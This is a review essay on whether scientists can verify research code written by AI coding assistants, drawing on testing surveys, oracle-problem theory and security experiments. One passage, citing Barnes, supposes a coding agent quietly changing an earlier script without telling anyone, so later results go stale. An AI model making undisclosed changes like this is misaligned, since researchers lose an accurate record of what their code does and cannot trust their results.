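# Whether scientists can verify code written for them by AI coding assistants

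## How scientists write and test code

Research code is code written to produce a scientific result. It can be a few lines that average a column of measurements, or a climate model of several hundred thousand lines. Scientists have mostly written it themselves, but many now ask an AI system to write it and then have to decide whether to trust it. How well they can do that depends a good deal on what they already knew about checking code and how much checking they usually did.

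An analysis script works on data that already exist. A medical researcher might write forty lines that read a table of patients, drop the patients without a blood-pressure reading, fit a regression and print one number for a paper. A simulation makes its own data by following the rules of a model step by step. *Testing Research Software* (Eisty, Kanewala and Carver, 2025) gives the example of Covasim, which simulates individual people during the Covid-19 pandemic to project infection rates and peak hospital demand, with or without measures such as school closures.

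If the hospital's database stores a missing blood pressure as 999 and the script looks only for blank cells, the script will treat 999 as a real reading and the regression will still produce a result. This is a silent failure, a run that ends without an error message but gives a wrong result. It is worse than a crash because the researcher may not know that anything went wrong.

Verification means checking that code computes what its author meant it to compute, which includes finding the 999s. Validation means checking that what the code computes is the right description of the world for the scientific question, such as whether a straight line is a sensible way to relate blood pressure to age. In *Testing Scientific Software*, a review of 62 studies published before 2013, Kanewala and Bieman (2014) warn that computational scientists do not use the two words consistently. They also describe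 how scientists build a simulation by turning a theory into a model that a computer can handle in discrete steps, then the model into an algorithm, and the algorithm into code. Mistakes can enter at any stage, and a scientist who is very good at judging the theory may not be skilled at judging the code.

The software industry's standard tool for verifying code is the unit test, a small automatic check that one piece of code returns the expected output for a given input. For example, a function that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius should return 100 when given 212. A regression test (unrelated to statistical regression) reruns old cases after somebody changes the code, to check whether the results are still the same. *Reproducibility in Research* (2015) counts both among the basics that scientists should learn and often have not. Because a regression test only compares new results with old ones,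 it won't catch an error that was already in the old results.

### Training and testing habits before AI

Most scientists who program taught themselves. *How Do Scientists Develop and Use Scientific Software?* (Hannay, Langtangen and colleagues, 2009) reports on an online survey that collected 1,972 responses from 40 countries in late 2008. About 97% of respondents called informal self-study important or very important for learning to develop software, and 60% said the same of learning from peers, 34% of formal education and 13% of training at work. Respondents spent about 30% of their working time developing software.

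The Software Sustainability Institute invited 1,000 randomly chosen researchers at each of 15 research-intensive British universities to take a short survey, and 417 replied. *It's impossible to conduct research without software* (Hettrick, 2014) reports that 56% of the respondents developed their own software, and that 21% of those developers had no training in software development. The 56% may be too high, because only 3% of those invited replied, and people who care about software were probably more likely to do so. The share also differed greatly between fields. Of the researchers funded by the council for particle physics and astronomy, 93% wrote their own software, compared with 10% of those funded by the arts and humanities council.

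*Software Use in Astronomy* (Momcheva and Tollerud, 2015) found that 57% of the astronomers surveyed had received some software training, but only 8% called it substantial. Scientists who mostly write their own software don't seem to be much better prepared. In *A Survey of Computational Tools in Solar Physics* (2020), 44% of this group reported a lot of formal training, compared with 37% of all respondents, a a difference within the survey's margin of error. More encouragingly, students in the same survey were twice as likely as faculty and staff scientists to have had a lot of training.

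Reading code is a separate skill from writing it, and it matters more when an AI writes the code. In *Exploring Code Comprehension in Scientific Programming*, Chen, Wong and colleagues (2025) asked 57 researchers at the University of Hawaiʻi how often they had trouble understanding scientific code written by other people. About 55% answered "sometimes" and 38% "often". The sample was small, came from one university and consisted mostly of professors. Still, these were experienced people, and they may have similar trouble with AI-generated code, since they didn't write that either.

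Surveys disagree about how much scientists test their code, largely because they reached different populations. For *A survey of the state of the practice for research software*, Carver and colleagues (2022) wrote mainly to holders of US federal research grants. About half of the respondents who develop software (231 of 453) said they used unit tests frequently, and roughly a quarter said they used regression tests frequently. Only 34 of 99 had a colleague review their code most or all of the time. Eisty and colleagues used the mailing lists of research software engineers, who build software for scientists professionally. Of their 131 respondents, 116 used unit tests and 106 used regression tests.

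Scientists in general probably test their code no better than that second group, whose members still reported a lot of improvisation. Only 17 of the 131 had taken a course on software testing as part of a degree. Nearly all designed their tests by hand, and 36 had someone on the project whose job included testing. Well over half said they often had difficulty working out what the correct output of a test should be, which software researchers call the test-oracle problem.

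Scientists neglected testing even though many considered it important. In the survey by Hannay and colleagues, 60% rated software testing as important or very important to their work, while 47% believed they understood it well. Of the eight software-engineering topics in the questionnaire, testing was the one where understanding fell furthest short of importance.

### Why laboratories do not work like software companies

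Unlike a company building a payroll system, a scientist often cannot write down beforehand what a program must do, because the program exists to explore a problem that nobody understands yet. Its requirements change with each result. The scientist is usually also the user, so there is no separate customer to complain about faults. Much research code also begins as a script for one figure or one paper, and writing tests for a script that will be used for a week seems a poor use of time. But some of these scripts stay in use and grow, and Hannay and colleagues remark that the need for proper engineering tends to become visible only when it is too late.

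Scientists use plots for much of the checking that other programmers do with tests. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses a 2025 survey of researchers who program. It calls many of the differences from industrial practice legitimate and mentions the expert's choice of diagnostic plots as a form of testing. Plots can be good tests. For example, a scatter plot would immediately expose blood pressures recorded as 999, because no living patient has one that high. But a plot reveals only errors that look odd. If the script dropped the wrong twentieth of the patients, the plot would look normal.

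Kanewala and Bieman report that scientists tend to treat the code and the model as one thing, so they run tests to see whether the theory holds up. This makes code faults hard to find, because scientists respond to a strange result by re-examining the theory. The review cites scientists who thought they needed to change the physics in their model, or invent a new algorithm, and later discovered that the problem was a small fault in the code. A fault that produces an unsurprising result may be worse, since nobody has a reason to look for it.

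### How reliable the code was

AI-written code should be compared with the code scientists actually write, which has flaws of its own. One striking measurement of such code comes from the oil and gas industry, where companies process underground echoes to map the rock. Because these companies were rivals, each had secretly written its own version of the same software. In a 1994 study (abstract reprinted in Wilson, 2021, *How Reliable is Scientific Software?*), Les Hatton and Andy Roberts gave nine of these packages the same data and settings and compared the results.

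*The T-Experiments* (Hatton, 1997) compared nine data-processing packages, all written in Fortran. The main comparison used 14 processing steps that followed published mathematical specifications, and a 46-page document fixed every setting. Each step's output fed the next, and the researchers compared the packages after each one. After the first step, which only reads and reformats the data, the packages agreed to within about 0.001%, apart from two small errors that the developers later confirmed. By the fourth comparison point, the spread was around 8%. At the end, where a geologist would begin to interpret the picture, it was around 100%. The packages had gone from agreeing to six significant figures to agreeing to one, and geologists needed two or three to decide where to drill.

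Disagreement alone does not prove that there were bugs, because long numerical calculations can magnify harmless rounding differences and seismic data are noisy. But Hatton pointed out that one such package gave results that agreed to four figures when it ran on different computers with different compilers, so rounding and hardware could not explain most of the loss. The researchers also reported discrepancies to developers several times, and each time the developers found and corrected a fault and the discrepancy disappeared. Some of the faults were ordinary mistakes, such as counting from the wrong position in a list, which shifted the data by one or two samples.

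The differences also tended to follow the structure of the data, so they could be mistaken for real geological features, and no one package was consistently at fault. Hatton's later review of the experiment, *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, adds that some of the faults had stayed hidden through many years of running time. The companies involved had quality procedures and written testing policies, which is more than most university groups had.

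The result may not apply more widely, because it concerns one industry and software that is now more than thirty years old. This kind of experiment also cannot show which package, if any, was right. However, there are similar findings elsewhere. Wilson also reviews a 2019 comparison by Malik and colleagues of programs that turn sonar echoes into maps of the seafloor. Maps from the same data often differed by more than 5 decibels, a factor of about three in signal power. Large differences were present even just after the programs had read the raw data. Some came from how the programs calculated and others from different assumptions about the science, so this was partly a failure of verification and partly an unsettled question of validation.

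Hatton estimates that released software in general usually has between 1 and 10 remaining defects per thousand lines of code, and perhaps 0.1 in very good systems, though he cautions that people count lines in different ways. At face value, the usual range implies 2 to 20 defects in a released program of 2,000 lines. Many of these would never affect a result, but O'Brien and colleagues point to retractions in healthcare and public policy that resulted from coding errors the authors and the journal had missed.

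### The coding assistants

A coding assistant is an AI system that writes or edits program code from instructions in ordinary language. The first widely used ones, such as GitHub Copilot, worked as autocomplete, proposing how to continue a line the programmer had begun. With later chat systems such as ChatGPT, the researcher describes a task, receives code with an explanation, copies the code into a script and runs it. O'Brien (2025), in *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program*, expected this difference to affect how researchers check code. Autocomplete suggestions are shorter on average and suit a programmer who already knows what the next lines should do. People tend to turn to chat when they don't know how to do something, which also makes it hard for them to judge the answer. Most of the 199 researchers in O'Brien's May 2024 survey used chat.

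A coding agent runs the code, reads the results and revises its work without being asked at each step. Researchers using a chat assistant run the code themselves and see every error message, whereas an agent deals with most of those messages itself and hands over a program that runs. This saves a great deal of time, but the faults that remain when the researcher first sees the program are more likely to be ones that produce no error message.

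AI agents have improved very quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour on tasks that mostly involved software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. So a researcher can now hand over several days' worth of programming, with even odds of success on tasks like METR's. But METR used tasks with checkable answers for the 27-hour figure, and a scientist who asks for a new epidemic model usually has no such answer to check it against.

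## Theory: why wrong research code is hard to recognise

To test a program, somebody has to run it and decide whether the output is right. This requires a test oracle, which *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines as a procedure that distinguishes a program's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour. A printed conversion table can serve as the oracle for a function that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, but nobody has such a table for a new epidemic model.

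Elaine Weyuker's *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982) calls a program "non-testable" if it has no oracle, meaning no way to check whether its output is correct, or if working out the correct output would take impractically long. These programs include those that people write to find an answer they don't already have, as is the case with a lot of research code. Of the studies that Kanewala and Bieman reviewed, 30% reported the oracle problem as an obstacle to testing.

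Their review gives other reasons. Some models are so uncertain that several outputs would be acceptable, and an expert has to judge them. Because of rounding, a tester must choose how far a result may stray from the expected value before it counts as a failure. A generous tolerance lets small faults through, and in one experiment the review cites, researchers detected more faults when they tightened the tolerance.

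Barr and colleagues note that when no better oracle exists, the last resort is a person who looks at the output and judges it. Scientists do this constantly, and it can fail. Kanewala and Chen's *Metamorphic Testing* describes a program that reconstructs the shapes of large molecules from X-ray scattering. Its developers had relied on experts to say whether its output was correct. When the researchers deliberately put faults into the program and showed the experts the results, the experts could not tell that anything was wrong. The article gives no figures, so this is only an anecdote.

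### An example: 200 patients become 800 rows

Suppose a researcher has a table of 200 patients, one row each, and wants to know whether a treatment changed their blood pressure. A separate laboratory table has four rows per patient, because the hospital took blood at four visits. The researcher needs the laboratory values later in the paper, so the script joins the two tables, combining rows that have the same patient number. Each patient matches four laboratory rows, so the joined table has 800 rows and every blood pressure appears four times. The computer gives no error message, because joins normally work this way.

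The script then compares the treated and untreated groups. The difference between their average blood pressures does not change, because every patient appears four times. But the standard error, which measures how much that difference could vary by chance, shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so four times as many rows roughly halve it. The t statistic is the difference divided by the standard error, so it roughly doubles, say from 1.3 to 2.6. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatment did nothing, falls from about 0.19 to about 0.01. That is below 0.05, the usual threshold for a significant result, so the researcher now has a finding to publish, although the data include no additional patients.

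A scatter plot would not reveal the problem, because the copied points lie on top of the originals. The size of the effect is also believable, because it is the true difference in the data. Printing the number of rows would reveal the mistake immediately, but a researcher who sees a plausible result has no particular reason to do that.

### Substitutes for a known answer

Kanewala and Bieman's review lists nine ways to test a program without a proper oracle, and each has gaps. One is to have somebody write a second program for the same task and compare the results. As with the seismic packages, a disagreement doesn't show which program is wrong. If the two agree, they may still share a mistake. The review cites a study by Brilliant and colleagues which found that independently written programs can fail in the same way. In the patient example, a colleague who wrote a new script in another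 language but joined the same two tables would also get 800 rows and a t of 2.6.

A scientist can also test a limiting case, an extreme setting at which theory determines the answer. An epidemic simulation with a transmission rate of zero, for example, should produce no new infections. This test will catch some serious faults, but much of the code stops affecting the result at the limit. If the simulation counts contacts between people wrongly, multiplying by a rate of zero hides the error. For the patient data, the obvious limiting case is to give both groups identical blood pressures. The faulty script passes this test because the difference is zero, and so is t, whether the table has 200 rows or 800.

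Comparison with real measurements has a different weakness, because a mismatch alone cannot show whether the code or the scientific model is at fault.

Another method uses metamorphic relations, which are rules about how a given change to the input must affect the output. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the method to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen, S.C. Cheung and S.M. Yiu. Kanewala and Chen explain it with a program that averages two million numbers. The average is impractical to check by hand, but it must stay the same, apart from rounding, if the tester shuffles the list or appends a second copy of it. A larger change means the program has a bug. The tester can also use one relation for any number of tests by applying it to randomly generated inputs.

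Kanewala and Chen report that automatically chosen relations caught 191 of 212 faulty versions of three functions in the X-ray program whose faulty output the experts had failed to recognise. Another team caught 135 of 150 faulty versions of a program that simulates light passing through tissue, and also found real faults in it. However, both detection rates, about 90%, are for artificial faults. Software created the faults in the X-ray program by making small changes to the code, and these differ in kind from a misunderstanding of the data.

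Testing a metamorphic relation cannot reveal a fault that preserves the relation. A program that returned the median instead of the average would pass both the shuffling and the copying test. The copying test would also miss the fault in the patient script, because the patients' average blood pressure stays the same when every row appears four times. A better relation for that script would be that adding a fifth laboratory visit for every patient must not change the p-value for blood pressure. The faulty script would fail this test, and it would also fail a test on simulated patients whose treatment had no effect. But to think of this relation, the researcher would have to suspect that the laboratory table could affect the comparison.

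### What a passed check is worth

A simple formula gives the value of an imperfect check. Let *e* be the share of programs that are wrong, and let *d* be the probability that the check catches a wrong one. If correct programs always pass, the share of passing programs that are still wrong is

e(1 − d) / (e(1 − d) + (1 − e)).

If 200 of 1,000 programs are wrong, *e* is 0.2. A weak check with *d* = 0.3 catches 60 of the wrong programs and passes the other 140, along with the 800 correct ones. Of the 940 that pass, 15% are wrong. The check has reduced the risk only from 20% to 15%, but a researcher who sees the code pass may feel much more reassured than that reduction justifies. A strong check with *d* = 0.9 passes only 20 wrong programs, which is 2.4% of the 820 that pass. If a check also rejects some correct programs, the share of wrong ones among those that pass is slightly higher.

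Adding a second weak check helps only if it catches mistakes that the first one missed. Two checks with *d* = 0.3 that miss errors independently would let 98 of the 200 wrong programs through, and the share of wrong programs would fall to about 11%. If both checks miss exactly the same errors, the share stays at 15%. It therefore matters a great deal whether a check is independent, meaning that it does not share the code's assumptions or mistakes.

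Better code helps as well. If only 2% of programs were wrong to begin with, even the weak check would leave 1.4% wrong, less than the 2.4% left by the strong check with worse code. A researcher may therefore reasonably trust a very reliable coding assistant after light checking. But laboratories rarely know the initial error rate or *d* for their own work, and *d* also varies with the type of mistake. A set of tests might catch 90% of swapped plus and minus signs but none of the duplicated rows.

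### Too many paths to test

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, argue that testing everything a program can do, which might otherwise get around these uncertainties, is infeasible for all but very short programs. The reason is branches, the points where a program does one thing or another depending on a condition. Each two-way branch can double the number of paths through the program, so a program of M lines with a branch every N lines has 2^(M/N) paths. With a branch every ten lines, which they consider typical, a 1,000-line program has 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. They calculate that testing them all at one per second would take some ten trillion lifetimes of the universe.

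They put the practical limit for full testing at about 300 lines, which they say would take somebody five to ten years. But their formula gives about a billion paths for 300 lines, or 34 years of testing, so the limit should be nearer 280. The correction makes little difference, because much scientific software runs to tens of thousands of lines. Automated testing doesn't remove the problem, because the testing program also has to be tested.

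Symons and Horner also doubt that testers can rely on a sample of a program's runs. A researcher can judge a thermometer from about a hundred readings, because ordinary statistics describes how its errors vary. They argue that this doesn't work for software, since a program may work on a hundred paths and fail on the next. But they accept that tests can show a program to be reliable under the exact conditions tested, and a researcher who runs a script once on one table needs only the path of that run to be right. The patient script may have no branches. In that case every run tests its only path, and the duplicated rows are missed because nobody knows that t should have been 1.3. The number of paths is a serious obstacle to testing a climate model, but it explains little about why errors in short analysis scripts go unnoticed.

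In *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification* (2019), Symons and Horner ask whether any method could decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program does what the specification requires. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it will eventually stop. Since "this program must stop" is a possible specification, no procedure can check every program against every specification.

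Symons and Horner add a proof that does not depend on Turing's result and applies to any software that has to do arithmetic. A theorem of logic implies that the usual basic axioms of arithmetic hold for infinitely many mathematical structures besides the ordinary whole numbers. Full verification, as they define it, would require a separate check against each of these structures, which would take infinite time. An engineer might object that "correct arithmetic" just means arithmetic with ordinary numbers. They reply that nothing in principle keeps the other structures out of a specification, and that a similar argument works without them. The objection still has some force in practice, and they concede that probably no scientist working on verification is pursuing the goal they prove impossible. The proof does not rule out verifying one particular program against one particular specification.

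Newman (2015), in *Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt*, argues that large programs need not be beyond human understanding and that software becomes opaque through poor engineering. Newman was replying to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who had argued that human limits make it impossible for anyone to know every step that matters in a computer simulation. In Newman's view, checking every path is impossible but unnecessary if the developers have divided the program into parts that people can understand and test separately. For example, a program of 1,000 lines could consist of twenty functions of fifty lines, each with five branches and therefore 32 paths. Covering every path within the functions would take 640 tests, compared with 10^30 for the undivided program. This works only if the functions affect one another solely through the values they pass.

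Newman cites a case study of a large commercial system with six releases over 17 years. Correcting a defect that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes as correcting one within a single component, and defects that spanned components were six to eight times more likely to persist from one release to the next. In a companion abstract, *Data Quality Implications of Scientific Software Complexity* (2015), Newman adds that nobody should take simulation results on trust, because defects are a normal part of any software development.

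Newman seems to be right that good design makes the number of paths manageable, but it helps less with the oracle problem. In the patient example, the code that joins tables and the code that compares groups both work correctly, and each could pass every test its developer wrote. The mistake is in using one after the other. Good engineering is also hard to count on in laboratories, where most programmers taught themselves.

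### What changes when an AI wrote the code

In 1985 the computer scientist Peter Naur argued that programming consists mainly of building a theory of what the program does and why. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) summarises Naur's view that this theory is mainly in the programmer's head rather than in the code, and infers that people who use coding agents must still build and hold the theory themselves. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) argues instead that, because agents remember nothing from one session to the next, the theory has to be in the code, where people can inspect and run it.

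The patient example suggests that code can carry only part of the theory. A careful reader can see that the script joins two tables, but not whether anybody intended to count each patient four times. A scientist who wrote the join can try to remember what it was for, but if an AI wrote it, a person may never have considered the question. *The Nature of Technical Debt in Research Software* (2026) calls this missing understanding "cognitive debt" and warns that AI tools could increase it. This warning is an argument rather than a finding, because the study's interviews took place in 2023 and 2024 and included no direct questions about AI.

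*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports an experiment in which 35 students, academics and software developers each wrote one small piece of Java code themselves and produced another with an AI chat assistant. They then searched both for errors the experimenters had planted. On average, they found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written themselves and finished the search 20% faster. Participants who relied heavily on the assistant and engaged little with the task understood the code significantly less well.

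These differences are modest, but the assistant was a small model with its reasoning mode switched off, far weaker than current ones. When the researchers tested it on one of the tasks, its first attempt failed in all ten trials, so participants probably had to work through its code to repair it. People have less reason to do that when a current agent delivers a finished program, so the gap in understanding may well be larger.

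The amount of code is another problem. In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, the astronomer Rory Barnes (2026) writes that an agent can produce thousands of lines in minutes, which people may then need days or weeks to verify. Barnes also warns that code may change after the researcher has checked it. An agent might alter the script for step 2 of a project without telling anyone, after step 8 has used the script's output. The result of step 8 would then be out of date without the researcher knowing.

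Many people ask the agent to write tests, but the tests may repeat its misunderstanding. Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that the researcher wants one row per laboratory visit. It joins the tables and writes a test requiring 200 patients with four visits each to produce 800 rows. The test passes, and *d* in the formula is zero for this mistake, however many similar tests the agent adds. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites experiments in which AI-written tests tended to record what the code did rather than what it should have done. Giving the AI a written description of the intended behaviour improves its tests, according to *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), but doesn't make them reliable.

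Barnes notes that unit tests do not prove that wrong code would fail, and recommends breaking the code on purpose, for instance by changing a "less than" sign to "greater than", to see whether any test fails. This technique, called mutation testing, is a good way to find tests that check nothing, and Barnes considers it especially important when one agent writes both the code and the tests. However, it would not expose the duplicated rows. If somebody broke the join, the test that requires 800 rows would fail as it should, and the researcher would conclude that it was a good test.

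### Why mathematical proofs are easier to check

An AI can also write a mathematical proof, and mathematicians can have good reason to trust it even if no person has read it. They use a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The theorem is an exact statement, usually much shorter than its proof. If the checker accepts the proof, people need to read only the statement and the definitions it uses, to make sure that it says what they meant.

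In Symons and Horner's terms, the theorem is the specification. When software has a specification, computers can check the software against it in a similar way. Symons and Horner describe model checking, which searches a system's possible states for violations of its specification. Engineers have used it on hardware circuits with at least 10^50 states, so a vast number of states does not always prevent checking. They have also used it on a control system designed to make buildings more resistant to earthquakes, and found errors in the original design, some of which would have made the buildings less resistant.

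Some parts of research code have exact specifications. A sorting routine must return the same numbers in ascending order, and an equation solver must return values that satisfy the equations. But an instruction such as "test whether the treatment lowered blood pressure, allowing for the laboratory results" leaves many choices open, including what counts as one observation. The researcher could add that the table used for the comparison must contain each patient exactly once, and a computer could check that in a fraction of a second. But the researcher has to supply this requirement, because a proof checker can only confirm that code meets the specification it is given. If the specification leaves the requirement out, a script that counts every patient four times could still satisfy it.

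## Controlled experiments on security and confidence

People often leave security out of a specification. A programmer who asks an AI for a login page wants one that strangers can't break into, but may ask only for one that works. Security researchers therefore ran some of the earliest controlled experiments on whether people notice when AI-written code runs well but is wrong. The participants wrote ordinary software rather than research code, and the early experiments used models that are now very old.

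### The Stanford experiment

The best-known experiment is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), who gave 47 people a series of short programming tasks. About two thirds were undergraduates, 19% were graduate students and 15% were professionals. The researchers randomly assigned 33 people to work with an AI assistant and 14 to work without one, making the AI group larger so they could see more of how people used the assistant. Everyone could search the web and had up to two hours.

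Perry and colleagues released the first version of the paper in November 2022, the month ChatGPT appeared. The assistant in their study ran on an older OpenAI model, codex-davinci-002. Participants typed text or code into a side window, the model continued it, and they could copy the result into their own program.

Two raters judged every answer for correctness and, separately, for security. For the encryption task, a secure answer had no security mistakes. A partially secure one might fail to let the recipient detect tampering, and an insecure one might use a trivial cipher that swaps letters. The researchers dropped a sixth task because its wording was too vague. For each of the other five tasks, the table gives the share of each group whose answers were fully secure.

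| Task | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message to prove who sent it (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open a file only if it is in a permitted folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add a name and age to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

In the signing task, the AI often chose a code library with an unsafe source of random numbers. In the folder task, its code typically checked only whether the file's address began with the name of the permitted folder. The address "/safedir/../secret" passes that check but leads out of the folder, because the two dots mean "go up one level". The C task gave mixed results. The AI kept answering in other programming languages, and no participant copied its output directly.

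These differences are less certain than they look because the control group, which had no AI, was so small that each person counts for 7 percentage points. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the AI group and 7% of the control group left their code for the database task open to an attack called SQL injection, a statistically significant difference. But their table of results gives 21% for the control group, which would make the difference far from significant. In a statistical model that adjusted for programming experience, security classes and student status, the AI group did worse overall across the five tasks, with a p-value of 0.056, just above the usual threshold for significance. No single task's result met the stricter threshold they used to account for testing several tasks at once.

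The participants also rated how far they agreed that they had solved each task securely. The AI group's average rating was higher on every task, including the four on which fewer of its answers were secure. Among people who wrote insecure encryption, the average rating was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without, though the control group had only two such people.

### Did distrust make the code safer?

Participants who trusted the assistant less wrote safer code. In the folder task, those with secure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 1.5 on average, compared with 4.0 for those with insecure answers. The gap was similar in the signing task, but only one person in the AI group solved that task securely.

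People who reworked their requests also did better. Participants could adjust the model's "temperature", which controls how varied its output is. In the encryption task, 20% of those who adjusted it gave insecure answers, compared with 70% of those who did not. Of the AI group's secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced.

The researchers did not assign anyone to distrust the AI or edit its code heavily, so these findings are correlations and don't establish that programmers should do either. A participant who already understood file addresses would have had reason to distrust the AI's code and would have known how to fix it. There is some sign of this in the encryption task, where participants with security experience copied 9% of the AI's outputs and those without it copied 22%. Participants also rated their trust after finishing the work, so somebody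 who had just found a mistake in the AI's code would naturally have given a low rating.

*Exploring the Role of Security Experience and ChatGPT Usage Strategies* (2026) reports a similar correlation among students repairing security flaws. Those who used ChatGPT in more varied ways got higher grades, even after the researchers accounted for expertise. The researchers treat this as a hypothesis for future experiments.

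In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 80 freelance developers to write the part of a website that stores new users' passwords. They randomly told some to use an AI tool, some to store the passwords securely, some to do both and some to do neither. The security instruction significantly improved the code, and it worked just as well when developers were also told to use AI. So reminding developers about security helps, whether or not distrusting the AI does.

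### Why another early experiment found little harm

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had a more reassuring result. They gave 58 students two weeks to write eleven functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and easily make dangerous mistakes. Half of the students had an autocomplete assistant that ran on code-cushman-001, a weaker OpenAI model than the one in the Stanford experiment. Three of the researchers then spent 66 person-hours reading all the code together, without knowing which group had written it.

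The researchers tested whether the AI group's rate of severe flaws per line was at most 10% higher than the control group's. For functions that compiled, meaning that the computer could translate them into a program, the data supported this (p = 0.04), and the AI group's average was lower. For functions that also passed basic tests, the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). In the AI group, students wrote 60% of the code and 63% of the flaws, so the model's code was about as flawed as theirs.

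Counting flaws per line can make longer code look safer than it is. Two flaws in a 25-line function give a lower rate than two flaws in a 20-line function, but the longer function is no safer. The AI group averaged 2.21 severe flaws per function that compiled, slightly more than the control group's 2.09. Its advantage per line may therefore partly reflect longer functions.

The two experiments conflict less than their conclusions suggest, since Perry and colleagues also found no clear harm in their C task. Their other tasks often depended on one piece of knowledge, such as how a file path can lead out of a folder, which someone given a plausible answer by the AI may never look up. But nearly everyone makes memory mistakes in C. Looking back on the experiment in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, Sandoval (2026) notes that a high rate of flaws in both groups can hide a difference between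 them, and that the result could be the opposite for web software.

The outcome measures differed too. Perry and colleagues graded whole answers, so one serious mistake could get an answer graded insecure, while Sandoval and colleagues counted flaws. The type of participant explains less of the difference in results, because most people in both experiments were students. But both samples were small, and of the 105 students who signed up for the C experiment, only 58 completed code that the researchers could analyse. The exit questionnaire in that experiment asked about participants' backgrounds, so it provides no evidence on confidence.

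### Experiments with newer assistants

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*. They had 159 developers, mostly freelancers, build part of a website with no AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini or with the paid version. The researchers gave each working solution one point for each of five kinds of security flaw it avoided. The average scores were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. These differences were not statistically significant, though the paid version came close.

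AI seemed to help with some flaws and not others. About 40% of the solutions written without AI stored passwords insecurely, compared with 19% of those written with it. But around 95% of solutions in every group were open to cross-site request forgery, an attack in which another website makes a logged-in user's browser send commands. Only four participants mentioned trying to prevent it.

Despite these low scores, developers in all three groups thought their code was fairly secure. On a seven-point scale they rated its security at 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers excluded 30 people after assigning them to groups, either for using the wrong tools or, in the AI groups, for using none.

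In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 professional developers do one task with GitHub Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without it. The harder task was to let a program read a Gmail account with the owner's permission. Of the 22 developers who did it with Copilot, 20 produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 who did it without. No solution to either task was fully secure. The developers knew that the researchers would evaluate security, but they said their solution was insecure in only 11 of 88 self-assessments. Three of those 11 were for solutions written with Copilot and eight for solutions written without it, which was not a significant difference.

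Because nobody met the standard, the results cannot show which group was safer overall. They do show that most developers failed to recognise insecure code, including code they had written without AI. When the researchers later asked Copilot to review the code for security, it fixed 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified connection standard. But it gave no advice on three of the flaws that appeared in every solution to the Gmail task.

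People's confidence still exceeds the quality of their code, but it is much less clear that AI causes this. Perry and colleagues found that people using AI wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. In the newer experiments, people were overconfident with or without AI, and their code was about equally secure. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far weaker than current assistants, so code written with today's assistants may well be safer, but that doesn't mean people have become better at judging it.

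People in these experiments also took a fairly active part in writing the code, while a coding agent can leave them with little to do except review it. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers watched 15 professional engineers work with AI assistants. The engineers tended to think about security when reviewing code rather than when writing it, and the more experienced ones did not reliably do better.

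*SWE-chat* (2026) reports that, in real projects, a security scanner found flaws in mostly agent-written changes at about 3.8 times the rate for changes people had written alone. This evidence is observational, so it does not prove that the agents caused the difference. People may give agents different kinds of work, or check less carefully when they care less about the project.

### How far a security flaw resembles an error in research code

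These experiments are relevant to research code because security flaws, like many analysis errors, rarely show in normal use. A program that pastes a student's name straight into a database command works for every ordinary name and goes wrong only when somebody enters text containing another command. The script that counted every patient four times also ran normally and printed a believable result. Anyone who checks only that the code runs and the output looks sensible will miss both errors.

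One participant in the Stanford experiment did much the same with the signing task. The AI's code would not run because it lacked a line that loads a library. The participant worked this out from the error message, wrote some tests and submitted the code once it passed them, but the code was still insecure. Glas, Nirschl and colleagues argue in *Insecure by design?* that less experienced developers often treat working code as good enough because they don't know what else to look for.

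Security flaws differ, however, in how they can be found. Many programs share the same types of flaw, and a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration, lists the known types. Scanners search code for patterns that match them. Inserting untrusted text into a database command is dangerous in almost any program, so a scanner can flag it regardless of the program's purpose. Another tool, the fuzzer, feeds a program random inputs and checks for crashes. A crash nearly always indicates a fault, so it serves as a ready-made test oracle.

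Whether analysis code is wrong depends on the study. The join that duplicated the patients might have been correct in a study of hospital visits. A scanner could flag every join that adds rows, but somebody who knows the study would still have to decide which ones were wrong. The reminder that worked for Yardim and colleagues may not work for analysis code either, because it relied on a standard method for storing passwords securely that a developer or an AI can look up, and "make sure the analysis is right" does not point to one.

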